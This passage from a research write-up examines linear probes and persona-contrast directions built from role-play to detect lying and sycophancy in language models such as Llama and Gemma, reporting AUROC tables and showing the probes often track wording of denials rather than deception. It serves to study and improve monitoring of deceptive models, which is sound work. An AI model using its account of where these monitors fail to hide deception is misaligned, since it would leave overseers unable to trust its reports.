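Another way to get a subspace is to have the model play characters. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. The model answered the same ten questions in each role. Mahadik and Skapars then averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and then over the ten questions, which gave one vector per role.

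They subtracted the average honest role vector from the average deceptive role vector to get a persona contrast, which is a difference of means over roles instead of individual lies. They also ran PCA on the role vectors and trained logistic regression on labelled lies using only the first three components.

Both methods transferred to deception and sycophancy datasets that were not used to build the vectors. For most pairs of training and test sets, logistic regression on the persona components beat logistic regression on all the activations, with the largest gains where the ordinary probe was weak. The persona-component probe sometimes did worse on new examples from its own training dataset, as expected if the restriction removes features that help only on that dataset. The test sets had only 22 to 201 examples, so a single comparison is weak evidence. An AUROC of 0.7 measured on the smallest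 set has a standard error of about 0.11.

Later in 2026, Al Zami and colleagues extended the method to four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They added ten roles, four that deny knowledge they have and six honest counterparts. The table shows the average AUROC when labelled data come from one dataset and the test data from another:

| Method | Source of the direction | Llama-3.3-70B | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen2.5-72B |
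|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all activations | One dataset of lies | 0.732 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.559 |
| Logistic regression, three original persona components | One dataset of lies | 0.639 | 0.760 | 0.863 | 0.476 |
| Logistic regression, three extended persona components | One dataset of lies | 0.866 | 0.704 | 0.874 | 0.539 |
| Original persona contrast | Role-play | 0.832 | 0.633 | 0.700 | 0.451 |
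| Extended persona contrast | Role-play | 0.916 | 0.810 | 0.921 | 0.453 |

The first three rows use the same estimator and labelled data, so they isolate the effect of the subspace. The original persona components helped on Mistral and Gemma but hurt on Llama and Qwen. The extended components helped on Llama and Gemma and made little difference on Mistral and Qwen. A persona subspace is therefore reasonable to try, but its benefit depends on the model and the roles.

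The extended persona contrast beat the ordinary probe on three of the four models, by 0.09 to 0.18. The training data changed along with the estimator, so this result does not show that the difference of means caused the improvement. Separating their effects would require logistic regression trained on the role-play answers and a difference of means trained on the lies, and Al Zami and colleagues report neither.

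The results for logistic regression with better data suggest that much of the lead comes from the role-play. On Llama, the probe trained on several datasets at once scored 0.915 with the knowledge reports excluded, against 0.917 for the extended contrast. The probe trained on Llama's own lies came within 0.021 of the extended contrast, averaged over the five benchmark datasets.

The order reversed on an outside test, a lie-detection competition called Aletheia's Quest that used prompted liars and models fine-tuned to lie. Logistic regression trained on prewritten pairs of honest and deceptive answers averaged 0.784 over eight datasets, while the extended contrast averaged 0.705. Including the models' reasoning in the tokens raised the extended contrast to 0.799, a gain larger than its original deficit.

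The choice of layer could also change which probe scored higher. On Gemma, the extended contrast scored 0.921 at block 31 of 62 but 0.425 at block 28, while the ordinary probe stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. Of the 16 depths tested in each model, the contrast led at all 16 on Llama, nine on Mistral, seven on Gemma and six on Qwen. Al Zami and colleagues fixed the middle layer in advance, which protects against picking a layer for its good result, but the result for three of the four models would look weaker at many other depths.

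Two results also cast doubt on whether the contrast captures deception specifically. Without the knowledge reports, the direction that transferred best on Llama came from sycophantic and blunt roles, none of them deceptive, and averaged 0.936. The ten added roles raised Llama's benchmark average by 0.101, but adding randomly chosen, unrelated roles to a random contrast raised its average by at least that much about one time in six.

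More varied role-play didn't help either. Al Zami and colleagues expanded the 30 questions to 150, covering different topics and kinds of manipulation. On Llama, the full set gave an average of 0.881, while one family of ten original questions gave 0.911. Much of the loss came from questions where the honest role truthfully says it doesn't know. These replies put the wording of a denial on the honest side of the contrast, but nearly all the lies in the knowledge reports are denials.

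### Lies and honest answers with the same words

Knowledge reports show most clearly how much a persona contrast relies on wording. Al Zami and colleagues built one contrast for Llama from the new roles alone, and it detected denials of knowing the answer whether or not they were lies. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know the answer.

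They also tested the persona contrasts on the replies with identical wording, and for this test they built a new direction from better-matched data. They took 60 questions whose answers the model knows and 60 whose answers nobody could know, and wrote the same denials as the model's reply to each. The difference of means between the two groups can't include the wording of the reply, because the wording is the same on both sides. The table shows the AUROC on matched replies, with the level that only 2.5% of random directions exceed:

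| Direction | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, honest and deceptive instructions | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.481 |
| Original persona contrast | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.504 | 0.484 |
| Extended persona contrast | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.518 | 0.624 |
| Known minus unknowable questions | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |
| Random directions, upper limit | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |

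The Gemma column is weak evidence because it has only 34 lies and its replies share only an opening sentence, not their full text. The original persona contrast does better than a lucky random direction on Mistral, but neither persona contrast does on Llama or Qwen.

The last two kinds of direction in the table use the same estimator, a difference of means, but their training data control for different things. The persona contrasts still include differences in speaking style between the roles. The direction from known and unknowable questions removes differences in the wording of the reply, and it does better than both persona contrasts on three of the four models. Its lead over logistic regression is small on Llama and could be chance, but on Mistral the lead is 0.073, which is clear.

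This direction may detect topic or phrasing rather than knowledge, because both differ between the known and unknowable questions. A classifier given only the text of the 120 questions could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. A second set of more closely matched questions lowered that figure to 86% and produced almost the same direction. The lies and honest denials in the test also follow different questions. When the replies were not matched, the direction was much less reliable, and its AUROC on a separate set of Gemma's own lies was 0.236.
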